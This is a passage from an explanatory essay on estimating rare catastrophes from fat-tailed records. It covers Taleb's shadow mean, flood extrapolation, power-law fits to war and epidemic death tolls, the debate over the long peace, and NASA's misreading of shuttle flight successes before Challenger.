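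Sample means from such a distribution usually fall below the true mean. If α = 1.2 and the minimum loss is $1 million, the true mean is $6 million. Losses above $1 billion contribute a quarter of that mean, but only about 1 loss in 4,000 is that large. About 97.5% of samples of 100 losses therefore contain none, and their averages have a mean of about $4.5 million. In the other 2.5%, the average is typically around $22 million, but a few enormous losses raise the mean of these averages to about $65 million. The sample mean is correct on average over all possible samples, but a person has only one record, and its mean will probably be too low. The second premise of the case against past frequencies rests on this effect, which depends on α being low. At α = 3, the effect is small.

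### The shadow mean

Taleb's remedy is to estimate α first and then calculate the mean it implies, αL/(α − 1). He calls this a shadow mean because it includes events missing from the record. In his simulation of 100,000 samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, this method estimated the true mean much more reliably than the sample average did. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb later applied the same idea to deaths in war.

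The five losses from the Hill example show why the method is both appealing and dangerous. Their plain average is 3.1 times the threshold, while the shadow mean, with α̂ = 1.12, is 9.2 times the threshold. If the largest loss had been 4 instead of 8, the shadow mean would have been 4.1 times the threshold. The Hill estimator slightly overestimates α on average, so Taleb multiplies the estimate by (k − 1)/k. For five observations, this correction lowers α̂ to 0.90, which makes the mean infinite.

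Five data points are too few for a serious study, but the difficulty remains in larger samples when α is close to 1. At α = 1.3, the mean is 4.3 times the minimum, and at α = 1.1 it is 11 times. In one version of his calculation, Taleb excludes estimates of α at or below 1 so that a mean exists. If the tail is a power law, the shadow mean is good evidence that the sample average is too low, but when α is close to 1 it gives only a rough idea of the size of the gap.

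### Where extrapolation can fail

A tail estimate depends on a handful of observations. A lognormal distribution might fit Taleb's plot of S&P 500 returns if he removed the crash of 1987, so the case for a power law relies heavily on one day. *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* warns that sparse data can bias common estimates of extreme risk as well as make them uncertain.

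Analysts also make different choices about the same record. *Characterizing the deep uncertainties surrounding coastal flood hazard projections* (2018) compares several studies of one tide gauge at Norfolk, Virginia. One study fitted the yearly maxima, while others used readings above a threshold. One used data from 1927 to 2007, and another used hourly readings from 1928 to 2013. At least one gave no 100-year level because the record was shorter than 100 years, although the Dutch design height depends on extrapolating beyond the record.

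Extremes often arrive in clusters, but the standard theorems assume independent observations. One storm can push the water above the threshold on several successive tides, and counting each tide separately would overstate the number of independent events. Analysts therefore keep only the highest reading from each cluster, but two of the Norfolk studies used different minimum gaps between readings to define separate storms, one day in one study and three days in the other.

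Counting records is a simple test for dependence. In n independent observations from one distribution, the expected number of records, including the first value, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For about 17,000 trading days, this is roughly 10.3. Taleb found 9 record losses in the S&P 500, close to the expected number, but 16 record gains. When he shuffled the days at random, he got a count that high only about once in 40 tries.

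Conditions may also change. *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood*, an account of the 1953 flood, reports that the country was sinking by about 15 centimetres a century relative to the sea, so the same storm would reach higher up a dyke over time. Statisticians can remove a steady trend like this before fitting the tail, as *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) does. Changes in how people record events are harder to correct for. In the European data, the share of losses that were extreme fell over time, but Pacifici and colleagues think this was largely because people began to report more small and medium losses.

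The most serious assumption is that the next extreme will come from the same mechanism as the previous ones. About 8,200 years ago, an undersea landslide off Norway sent a tsunami into the North Sea. A curve fitted to a century of storm surges contains no information about landslides, even when it is used to estimate a 10,000-year water level, a period long enough to include that tsunami. Dykes can also fail before water reaches the top, if seepage washes out the soil beneath them. The old Dutch standards focused on water flowing over the dykes, according to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, and the government introduced new ones in 2014.

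Taleb doubts that anyone can put precise numbers on remote events. He writes that "small probabilities are incomputable", particularly where tails are fat, and recommends limiting one's exposure to a disaster rather than trying to calculate its probability. Yet he also wants governments to base policy on extreme value theory where tails are fat, and much of his own work uses it. These positions are compatible if the theory is used mainly to show whether an estimate is too high or too low. He thinks analysts can often tell that people are underestimating the risk of a remote event without being able to say how large that risk is.

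Part of his reason is that uncertainty about α doesn't cancel out. Suppose the best guess is 2, but 1.5 and 2.5 are equally plausible. At α = 2, the chance that an event above the threshold is more than 100 times the threshold is 1 in 10,000. At 1.5 it is 1 in 1,000, and at 2.5 it is 1 in 100,000. The average of the chances at 1.5 and 2.5 is about 1 in 2,000, five times the figure from the best guess. New data also tend to correct an estimate of α that is too high faster than one that is too low. The collapse of Argentina's stock market on 12 August 2019 lowered the estimate in a single day, but raising it by as much would have taken many years of calm.

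## What does the history of wars imply about a war larger than any before?

Researchers have been fitting power laws to wars since the 1940s. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, counted "deadly quarrels" of every size and claimed that the sizes of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law. He also claimed that new wars broke out at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process), so a war was as likely to start in a year that followed a long calm as in any other. If both claims are right, the danger of war has no trend, and we can use past wars to estimate how often to expect a larger one.

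### Ninety-five wars

Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the Correlates of War list, a standard data set of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, excluding civilians. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with 7,061 or more battle deaths and found a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, which means a tail exponent α of about 0.53. This tail is very fat: the chance of a war exceeding a given size falls by a factor of only 1.44 when that size doubles, and the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

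The fit was good. When Clauset drew random samples from the fitted curve, 78% of them fit it less closely than the real wars did. The timing of wars was also consistent with a constant rate, though less clearly, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* challenges the constant rate by showing that the gaps between conflicts also follow a power law when armed disputes short of war are counted along with wars. Very long lulls would then be more common than Richardson's model implies, so a lull would be even weaker evidence that the world had changed.

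Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century, or about one such war every 161 years. Counting past wars gives nearly the same answer. One of the 95 wars on record was that deadly, and about 52 new wars start per century, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%. The power law matters only for wars deadlier than any on record.

### A billion battle deaths

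The Second World War killed about 16.6 million soldiers, so a war with a billion battle deaths would be 60 times larger. With α at 0.53, such a war is 60^(−0.53), or about 0.11, times as frequent. At a rate of one war the size of the Second World War every 161 years, a war with a billion battle deaths would occur once in roughly 1,400 years, which is about a 7% chance per century. Moving α by one standard error in either direction changes the average interval to about 1,100 or 1,900 years.

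Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) makes a fuller version of this calculation. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports his median wait as 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 95% chance of less than about 11,000. The two estimates are less close than they look, because 1,400 years is an average wait, and at a steady rate the median would be about 970 years. The difference is still small compared with Clauset's range.

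Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use the figure as a prediction. He wanted to know whether the rules that generate wars could have stayed the same throughout history. He thinks they couldn't have, because people have been fighting for long enough that a billion-death war should have happened by now. A simpler reason it didn't happen is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800.

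The main assumption in this calculation is that the tail continues at the same slope far beyond any observed war. In a war with a billion battle deaths, about one in eight people alive today would die as a soldier, and a power law doesn't account for armies running out of recruits. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller extrapolated further in *Only the Dead* (2019). He estimated that any new war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. With a new war every two years, that comes to about 1.5% per century. Such a war would have to kill essentially everyone, and no war in the data provides evidence about how, or whether, the last billion people would die.

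The estimate also depends on whether civilian deaths are counted. Clauset's data exclude them, but a nuclear war would probably kill mostly civilians. The Second World War killed about 73 million people including civilians, so a war that killed a billion people in total would be only about 14 times as large. If the same α applied to total deaths, the wait would fall to about 650 years.

Nuclear weapons existed for only the last 58 of the 181 years in the data and were used in one war. They make it possible to kill far more people in far less time, which should fatten the tail, but they may also deter governments from starting large wars. We can't separate these effects using the record. The Dutch could extrapolate from storm surges because they understood the mechanism and the tail was thin, but neither is true of wars.

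Clauset calls the constancy of war since 1823 "a profound mystery", because the number of states, the world's population and the weapons have all changed enormously since then. He raises the possibility that it is a coincidence, and that wars happened to become rarer in Europe while they became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. If so, there may be no stable process to extrapolate from.

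### The long peace

No war since 1945 has been nearly as large as the Second World War. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker treats this "long peace" as part of a wider decline in violence. He argues that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen over the centuries as empathy, self-control and reason have come to restrain violent impulses. He accepts that war sizes follow a power law, and has written that a war with a billion deaths is extremely unlikely but not astronomically so. Everyone in this debate accepts that battle deaths have fallen since 1945, but they disagree about whether the danger of a large war has fallen too.

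Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether chance could produce this pattern, he kept the dates of the 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the list. In 62% of these simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars. About 11% had a stretch as violent as 1914–1939. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes the view that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the violence before it.

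But the 62% is the chance that *some* stretch would be this quiet. Someone who already had reason to think 1945 was a turning point, because of nuclear weapons or the United Nations, can test that date alone. Of the 38 wars on the list since 1946, five were large, or about an eighth, compared with about a third of the earlier wars. If the 24 large wars were scattered at random through the list, the chance of finding five or fewer among the last 38 would be about 2%.

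Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, object to choosing 1945 because it follows the highest spike in the record, and a drop is natural after any spike. The objection is fair, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence for a change. The size of the overstatement depends on whether people would have picked 1945 without seeing the death counts.

Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb in 2016. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) summarises their argument as being that nobody can conclude that the danger stayed the same without directly comparing the periods before and after the war. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel then made that comparison. Their abstract, reprinted in HumanProgress' *A New Entry in the Decline of War Debate*, reports that the evidence for a change was stronger when they divided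 deaths by world population, and stronger still when they moved the break to 1950. After adding civil wars, they formally rejected the hypothesis of no change.

Other statisticians have used the data to estimate when a change occurred. In a University of Oslo blog post, Nils Lid Hjort analysed Clauset's data and reached partly different conclusions, finding that the sizes of wars most likely changed in 1965. In a 2020 paper, Céline Cunen, Hjort and Håvard Nygård also found evidence of a change. Hjort's first analysis allowed for only one change, whereas Fagan and colleagues fixed neither the number of changes nor their dates, and first tested their method on simulated power-law data. They found changes in the early to mid-19th century, on either side of the World Wars and around the end of the Cold War. If they are right, the process has neither stayed constant, as in Richardson's model,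 nor steadily improved, and whatever made wars deadlier in the early 20th century could happen again.

The outcome of this dispute makes only a modest difference to the estimated risk of a billion-death war. In Spagat and van Weezel's comparison, about 10% of wars before 1946 had 800,000 or more battle deaths, compared with perhaps 5% since. The tail exponents for the two periods were almost identical, at 0.54 and 0.55. So if the change is real, it may have roughly halved the frequency of very large wars without thinning the tail. That would lower the estimate for a billion-death war from one in 1,400 years to one in 2,800. The uncertainty about whether the tail extends to a billion deaths is much larger.

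### Counting deaths or shares of humanity

World population grew about sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so dividing war deaths by population makes almost any steady series of wars look like a decline. Clauset objects that this division assumes every person adds equally to the world's violence, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. The psychologist Robert Epstein asked whether Pinker would be satisfied with two million war deaths a year once the world had nine billion people.

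The right measure depends on the question. Clauset's raw counts seem the better starting point for finding out whether governments have become less prone to large wars. For a person's own risk, the right measure is the share of the population killed, as Pinker says. That share is also more relevant to whether a civilization survives, and by that measure the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the third century, were worse than the Second World War. Historians' estimates put their toll at about 38 million deaths, or 19% of everyone alive, compared with about 3% for the Second World War. In 2015, 19% of the world's population would have been about 1.35 billion people.

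Relative to world population, the equivalent of a billion-death war today may already have happened, though the old figures are uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths. The high estimates rest on a fall in the population recorded by the tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of census-takers. Deaths in modern wars can be just as hard to count. The Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China is usually estimated to have killed 20 million people, but Fagan and colleagues note that the Correlates of War data include only about 111,000 battle deaths, all from its final, international phase.

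### Two thousand years of conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used these older records despite their faults. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civilians. To allow for errors, they repeatedly redrew each death toll between its lowest and highest estimates, and in another test they randomly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. Neither change affected the tail much. Their raw figures give an α of about 0.67, which makes the tail a little thinner than Clauset's but still fat enough for an infinite mean.

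Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped the tail at the world's population, which makes the mean finite. After scaling all death tolls to the 2015 population, they calculated the mean implied by the fitted tail, called the shadow mean, for conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths. It was 36.9 million, compared with a sample mean of 17.7 million, so the record leaves out about half of the expected toll if the fitted tail continues all the way to the cap. Raising the cap from 7.2 to 9 billion people raises the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact cap matters less than the assumption that the tail reaches it.

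In their reply to Pinker, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that 0.1% of conflicts would kill 800 million people or more. Their data contain 504 conflicts since 1500, or nearly one a year, which implies about one such war per thousand years. Clauset's estimate for a war with a billion battle deaths is of the same order, even though he used different wars and defined war deaths differently. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the data, but less so about the extrapolation, because both estimates extend a power law well past the largest war on record.

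Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of a trend. They compare Pinker to the historian Henry Thomas Buckle. In 1858, Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining, citing nearly forty years of peace before the latest hostilities, but both World Wars occurred within the next century.

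### Could peace ever count against the model?

Critics can reasonably complain that the fat-tailed view of war isn't testable, because its believers can claim that either war or peace confirms it. If a third world war broke out, they would say they had warned of it, and if peace lasts, they can say that fat-tailed processes are usually quiet.

The best reply is that peace does count against Clauset's model, but slowly, and he has calculated how slowly. He extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future and compared it with simulated histories in which nothing had changed. After about another 100 years, 95% of the simulations had more large wars than the extended pattern, and at that point he would accept that the world had become more peaceful. His 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years. If there had been no large wars after 2003, that point would have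 come only a few decades sooner, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

The same point holds for the largest wars alone. If a war like the Second World War happens on average once every 161 years, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 60%, compared with 100% if such wars had become impossible. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence for Pinker's view. It favours even the complete abolition of such wars over an unchanged rate by only 1.65 to 1, and another century without one would raise this to about 3 to 1.

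This answers the logical complaint but not the practical one, because a government can't act now on the result of a test that finishes after 2100. Until then, saying that the data can't rule out a constant risk is much weaker than saying that the risk is constant. Clauset makes only the weaker claim, and says a change may well have happened but can't have been dramatic.

### How wars grow

Faster progress might come from studying how individual wars become large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines this using yearly battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large by starting intensely, lasting a long time or escalating. Duration alone explains little. One conflict in Ethiopia killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in its last four years.

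One analysis divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's. A ratio of 10 means the fighting became ten times deadlier. In 44% of cases the ratio was 1, partly because the data set sometimes spreads a war's total deaths evenly over its years. In the other cases the ratios varied enormously, and a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall by the same factor.

This matters for the tail because the ratios multiply. A war that kills 10,000 soldiers in its first year and then escalates tenfold twice kills 1.11 million in three years. If it de-escalates tenfold twice instead, it kills 11,100, a hundredth as many. In simulations, this process reproduced the sizes of civil wars, and with more intense fighting it also came close to the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years. Versions without escalation didn't produce enough large wars.

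Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, which helps to explain why their tail is thinner than that of interstate wars. The researchers found no such tendency in interstate wars, which gives some reason, beyond the fitted curve, to expect their tail to extend past the Second World War. But that finding rests on 97 yearly ratios from 18 interstate wars, all far smaller than the Second World War. The data would not show de-escalation that begins only at greater sizes, when states run out of soldiers, money or cities.

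## What does the history of epidemics imply about one that could end civilization?

Epidemics, like escalating wars, grow by multiplication, since each infected person can infect several more. They have also come closer than any war to killing most of humanity. The Black Death of the 14th century killed roughly a third of everyone alive, so estimating the risk of a civilization-ending epidemic requires less extrapolation than estimating the risk of a civilization-ending war.

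### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for about 39% of the total.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 1.62, which means an α of about 0.62, close to the figures for wars and low enough for an infinite mean. But the standard error was 0.52, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values below 1, for which the mean is finite. They accept in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite. They still prefer an infinite mean because of how their plots look, and they point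 out that the variance would be infinite anyway.

To test the result, they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and, in a separate test, randomly deleted up to seven epidemics. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 each time. These tests cover random errors and omissions, but not systematic gaps in the record. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) notes that the data contain 11 epidemics since 2008 but only one that began between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Corral also found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that the data omit. The data list COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020, so it fell below the threshold and had no effect on the fitted tail.

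### Capping the tail at the world's population

As they had done for wars, Cirillo and Taleb capped the tail at the world's population to make the mean finite. They did this with a change of variable:

1. Set a minimum death toll L and a maximum H, here the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion.
2. Replace each death toll Y with Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]. For small tolls, Z is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity.
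3. Fit the generalized Pareto tail to the values of Z. These have no upper limit, so an infinite mean is no longer absurd.
4. Convert the fitted curve back into death tolls, none of which can exceed H, and calculate the mean.

The transformation barely changes the data, raising the Black Death's toll from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Much larger tolls would change more. A toll of half the world's population would rise from 3.85 billion to 5.3 billion, and a toll of 99% would become about 35 billion.

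The resulting shadow mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. The published shadow mean seems too low for the fitted curve, whose shape and scale parameters imply a mean of about 57 million. The 20.1 million appears to come from a smaller scale parameter, derived for the tail of all 72 epidemics together.

A more basic problem is that the transformation takes the probability that an ordinary power law puts on death tolls larger than the world's population and moves nearly all of it to just below the cap. With ξ at 1.62, an epidemic that killed more than half of humanity would have about a 31% chance of killing more than 99%. If the power law stopped at the cap instead, the chance would be about 1%. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) calls the transformed curve "unphysical" because there is no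 reason to think that epidemics killing nearly everyone are so likely.

Corral tried other ways of ending the tail. With each curve starting at 200,000 deaths, he got means between 2.7 million and 29.9 million. Most of the curves were nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. He concludes that calculating the mean is pointless because the result mostly reflects the chosen model. The objection applies even more strongly to an epidemic that could end civilization, because it would probably lie in the range where the curves differ.

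### Power law or lognormal?

Corral also questions whether epidemics follow a power law at all. The thinner-tailed lognormal distribution fitted all 72 epidemics well. A power law fitted adequately only for the 21 largest, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. Even this is weak evidence for a power law, because when Corral simulated data from the lognormal, a power law fitted the largest 23 events adequately on average.

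The fitted exponent, α, also depends on the minimum death toll used to select epidemics. Corral's estimate was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and 0.45 for those above 364,000, and it rose past 1 at the highest thresholds, where few epidemics remain. A lognormal distribution produces this kind of increase, whereas α should stay roughly constant under a true power law.

The choice of curve greatly affects the mean. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that had reached that point. The 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million people. The lognormal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gave an infinite one. The lognormal figure is also unrealistic, since about half of it comes from death tolls above eight billion, roughly the world's population.

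The choice between a lognormal and a power law has much less effect on the estimated chance of a very large epidemic, so rejecting the power law does not remove the danger. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's lognormal and Cirillo and Taleb's power law both give about a 7.5% chance of more than 100 million deaths. For a billion deaths, the lognormal gives 1.2% and Cirillo and Taleb's curve gives 1.7%. For the deaths of half of humanity, they give 0.35% and 0.65%. Corral also fitted a power law to the 21 largest epidemics, which gives 4.5% for a billion deaths. That is further from Cirillo and Taleb's estimate than the lognormal's is, even though both curves are power laws fitted to the same record.

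Theory also gives a reason to expect a power law. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the epidemic dies out while still small. If R is above 1, it keeps growing until something stops it, unless it dies out early by chance. When R is exactly 1, the simplest model produces a power law with α = 0.5. Corral suggests that real epidemics may move towards R = 1 because people respond to a large outbreak by reducing contact, which lowers R.

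If that is the mechanism, we also have reason to doubt that the tail extends to the whole world population. In models of this kind, an epidemic with R near 1 reaches only a small part of a large population. Corral therefore thinks the upper limit is probably much lower than world population.

### Four centuries of severity

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the population cap by measuring each epidemic's intensity, which they defined as its deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration in years. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had ended some of them, and also excluded epidemics still under way, such as HIV and COVID-19.

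Epidemic intensities followed a generalized Pareto distribution over almost four orders of magnitude, with ξ = 1.40, or an α of about 0.71. One curve described many diseases over the whole period, so Marani and colleagues assumed that its shape doesn't change. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they used the fixed curve for intensity and estimated frequency separately from the count in each 20-year period.

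The most intense epidemic in the paper's data was the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 (the Spanish flu), which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. At the rate of new epidemics around 1918, an epidemic at least this intense would occur every 91 years on average. At the rate for 2000–2019, one would occur every 400 years. The paper gives a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for the 400-year figure, but this mainly allows for errors in historical death tolls, not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

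The 400-year estimate also combines the current frequency of epidemics with the severity of those before 1945. Better medicine could make it too pessimistic, but it could also be too optimistic, since new diseases may emerge more often as people change the environment. William Pan, one of the researchers, cites studies attributing most of the recent infections from animals to human encroachment on natural landscapes (Seah, *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*). If the rate of emergence tripled, the estimate would fall to 127 years.

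In a conference abstract with the same title as their published paper, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if people could develop a vaccine or treatment and begin distributing it within a year. The main text of the paper doesn't include this estimate, but its curve gives similar results. An epidemic that killed half of humanity in a year would occur about every 10,000 years, and one that killed two-thirds would occur about every 12,000, which is roughly a 1% chance per century for each. Both results require extending the curve to intensities about 90 to 120 times that of the Spanish flu.

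*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how unstable this kind of extrapolation can be. Its author fitted power laws to the worst years in Marani and colleagues' data, which go back to 1500, measuring each year by the share of humanity that died. The estimated annual chance of extinction ranged from 0.08% to about 1 in 10^34, depending on how many years the fit included. The lowest figure came from only two years of data, and the author doesn't treat it as reassuring. Nine of the ten worst years include epidemics in the Americas in the 1500s, and the author multiplied the recorded deaths for that century more than tenfold to allow for missing records.

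The survival of our species limits how high a plausible estimate can be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to derive an upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year for the risk of extinction, and the 0.08% figure is more than ten times that. Even one extinction per 12,000 years would exceed the limit, so the estimate by Marani and colleagues would be implausible as a long-run rate of extinction. But their estimate concerns the deaths of most people, not all, and it describes the present. Early humans lived in scattered groups, so a single disease could not easily have spread to all of them.

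### From a death toll to a collapse

The share of people an epidemic kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. The simplest epidemic model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour. In that model, a disease with an initial R of 2 eventually infects 80% of people. With an R of 3 it infects 94%, and with an R of 5 about 99%. A disease could therefore infect almost everyone in principle, but to kill 90% of humanity it would also have to kill nearly everyone it infected.

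It is difficult for a natural disease to both spread widely and kill most of the people it infects. People who die quickly have less time to infect others, and healthy people would have a strong reason to avoid anyone with such a deadly disease. Neither limit is absolute. HIV spreads for years before it causes serious illness, and Cirillo and Taleb put its toll at 30 million. Still, the fitted curves contain no information about these limits, so they can't show where the tail ends.

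According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live and left the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Civilization could end at a much lower death toll, if the survivors could no longer run governments, power grids or farms. No tail estimate tells us what that death toll would be.

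The Black Death is some evidence that an epidemic would have to kill a very large share of humanity to end civilization. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, it killed about 35% of the world's population, yet by 1485 the population was larger than before. Europe's kingdoms, church and universities survived too. But most people in the 14th century lived by farming and could carry on without distant suppliers. The Spanish flu struck industrial societies, but by the same figures it killed only about 2.5% of humanity, so nobody knows how an industrial society would cope with losing a third of its people. It has more knowledge and better medicine than a medieval one, but depends more on specialists and long supply chains.

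Sixteenth-century Mexico is a less comforting example. Cirillo and Taleb's list includes a smallpox epidemic that killed about 6.5 million people there in 1520, a year before the Aztec capital fell, and another epidemic that killed about 10 million from 1545. The Aztecs were also fighting a Spanish invasion, so disease alone didn't end their state. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post adds that the Americas had been isolated from a larger population that carried many diseases adapted to humans. The world as a whole has no such outside population, so the worst years in the record may overstate the natural risk today.

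*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several global dangers, reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate was 5% for a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100. The curve from Marani and colleagues gives about half that, if all the deaths occur within a year. The participants' median estimate for extinction from a natural pandemic was only 0.05%, so they apparently thought that a natural pandemic with a billion deaths would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone.

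### Pathogens that nature didn't produce

The same survey gave much higher figures for engineered pandemics, at 10% for a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. These imply about a 1 in 5 chance of extinction if an engineered pandemic kills a billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 0.01% from natural pandemics and 3% from engineered ones. His definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. These estimates are personal judgements, and there is no record of past engineered pandemics to test them against.

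The difference plausibly arises because evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A weapon designer could try to combine easy transmission, a long period without symptoms and high lethality, then release the pathogen in many cities at once. How feasible this is depends on biology and on what people can make. The death tolls of plague and smallpox provide little evidence about either, however well a curve fits them. They also give no reason to assume that the chance of such a catastrophe is high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue for more work on preventing extinction from biotechnology, but presume that the risk is low and describe their own estimates as rough.

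New tools could change which viruses people can make. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts worked through a scenario where a virus generated by AI is accidentally released. Exercises like these can reveal weaknesses in a government's response, but they don't measure how likely such an accident is.

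Researchers can model the steps that lead to a natural pandemic instead of extending a curve fitted to past epidemics. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature deaths, describes how Madhav and colleagues used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. They estimated separately how often a disease starts to spread among humans and how far it then spreads. A modeller could simulate the spread of an engineered virus in much the same way, but would have to guess how often someone would release one.

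## Why did successful flights mislead NASA before Challenger and Columbia?

Complex machines tend to fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, so engineers often have more evidence than modellers of engineered pandemics, who have to guess at steps that nobody has observed. A near miss or partial failure is a precursor if it shares a mechanism with the disaster and happens more often. NASA had years of precursors before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and years of different ones before it lost Columbia in 2003. Both times, its managers gave more weight to the damaged shuttles' safe landings than to the precursors.

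### Twenty-four successes

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Shuttles had flown 24 times before that without a loss. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

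Twenty-four successes couldn't settle this disagreement. By the rule of three, the count alone couldn't exclude a risk of up to about 12% per flight, or roughly one loss every nine flights. It also favoured the managers' figure only slightly, since the chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% probability after those flights. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from flight data alone.

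Other solid-fuel rockets had a longer record than the shuttle. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which roughly doubled the risk per flight. At a failure rate of 1 in 50 per booster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 38%, so NASA's run would have been unremarkable for a pair of ordinary rockets.

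NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. They also said crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". But the managers' figure for the risk of failure didn't reflect the engineers' judgement, since it was a thousand times lower than the engineers' own figure.

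### Burned seals

Feynman agreed that if the risk of failure really were 1 in 100,000, test flights would produce a string of successes and no precise estimate of it. But if the risk were much higher, he expected troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and both had occurred.

Each booster was built in sections, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. On some flights the gas burned away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by), and the design allowed for neither. In January 1985, after a shuttle had spent three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past a primary ring and reached the backup ring behind it.

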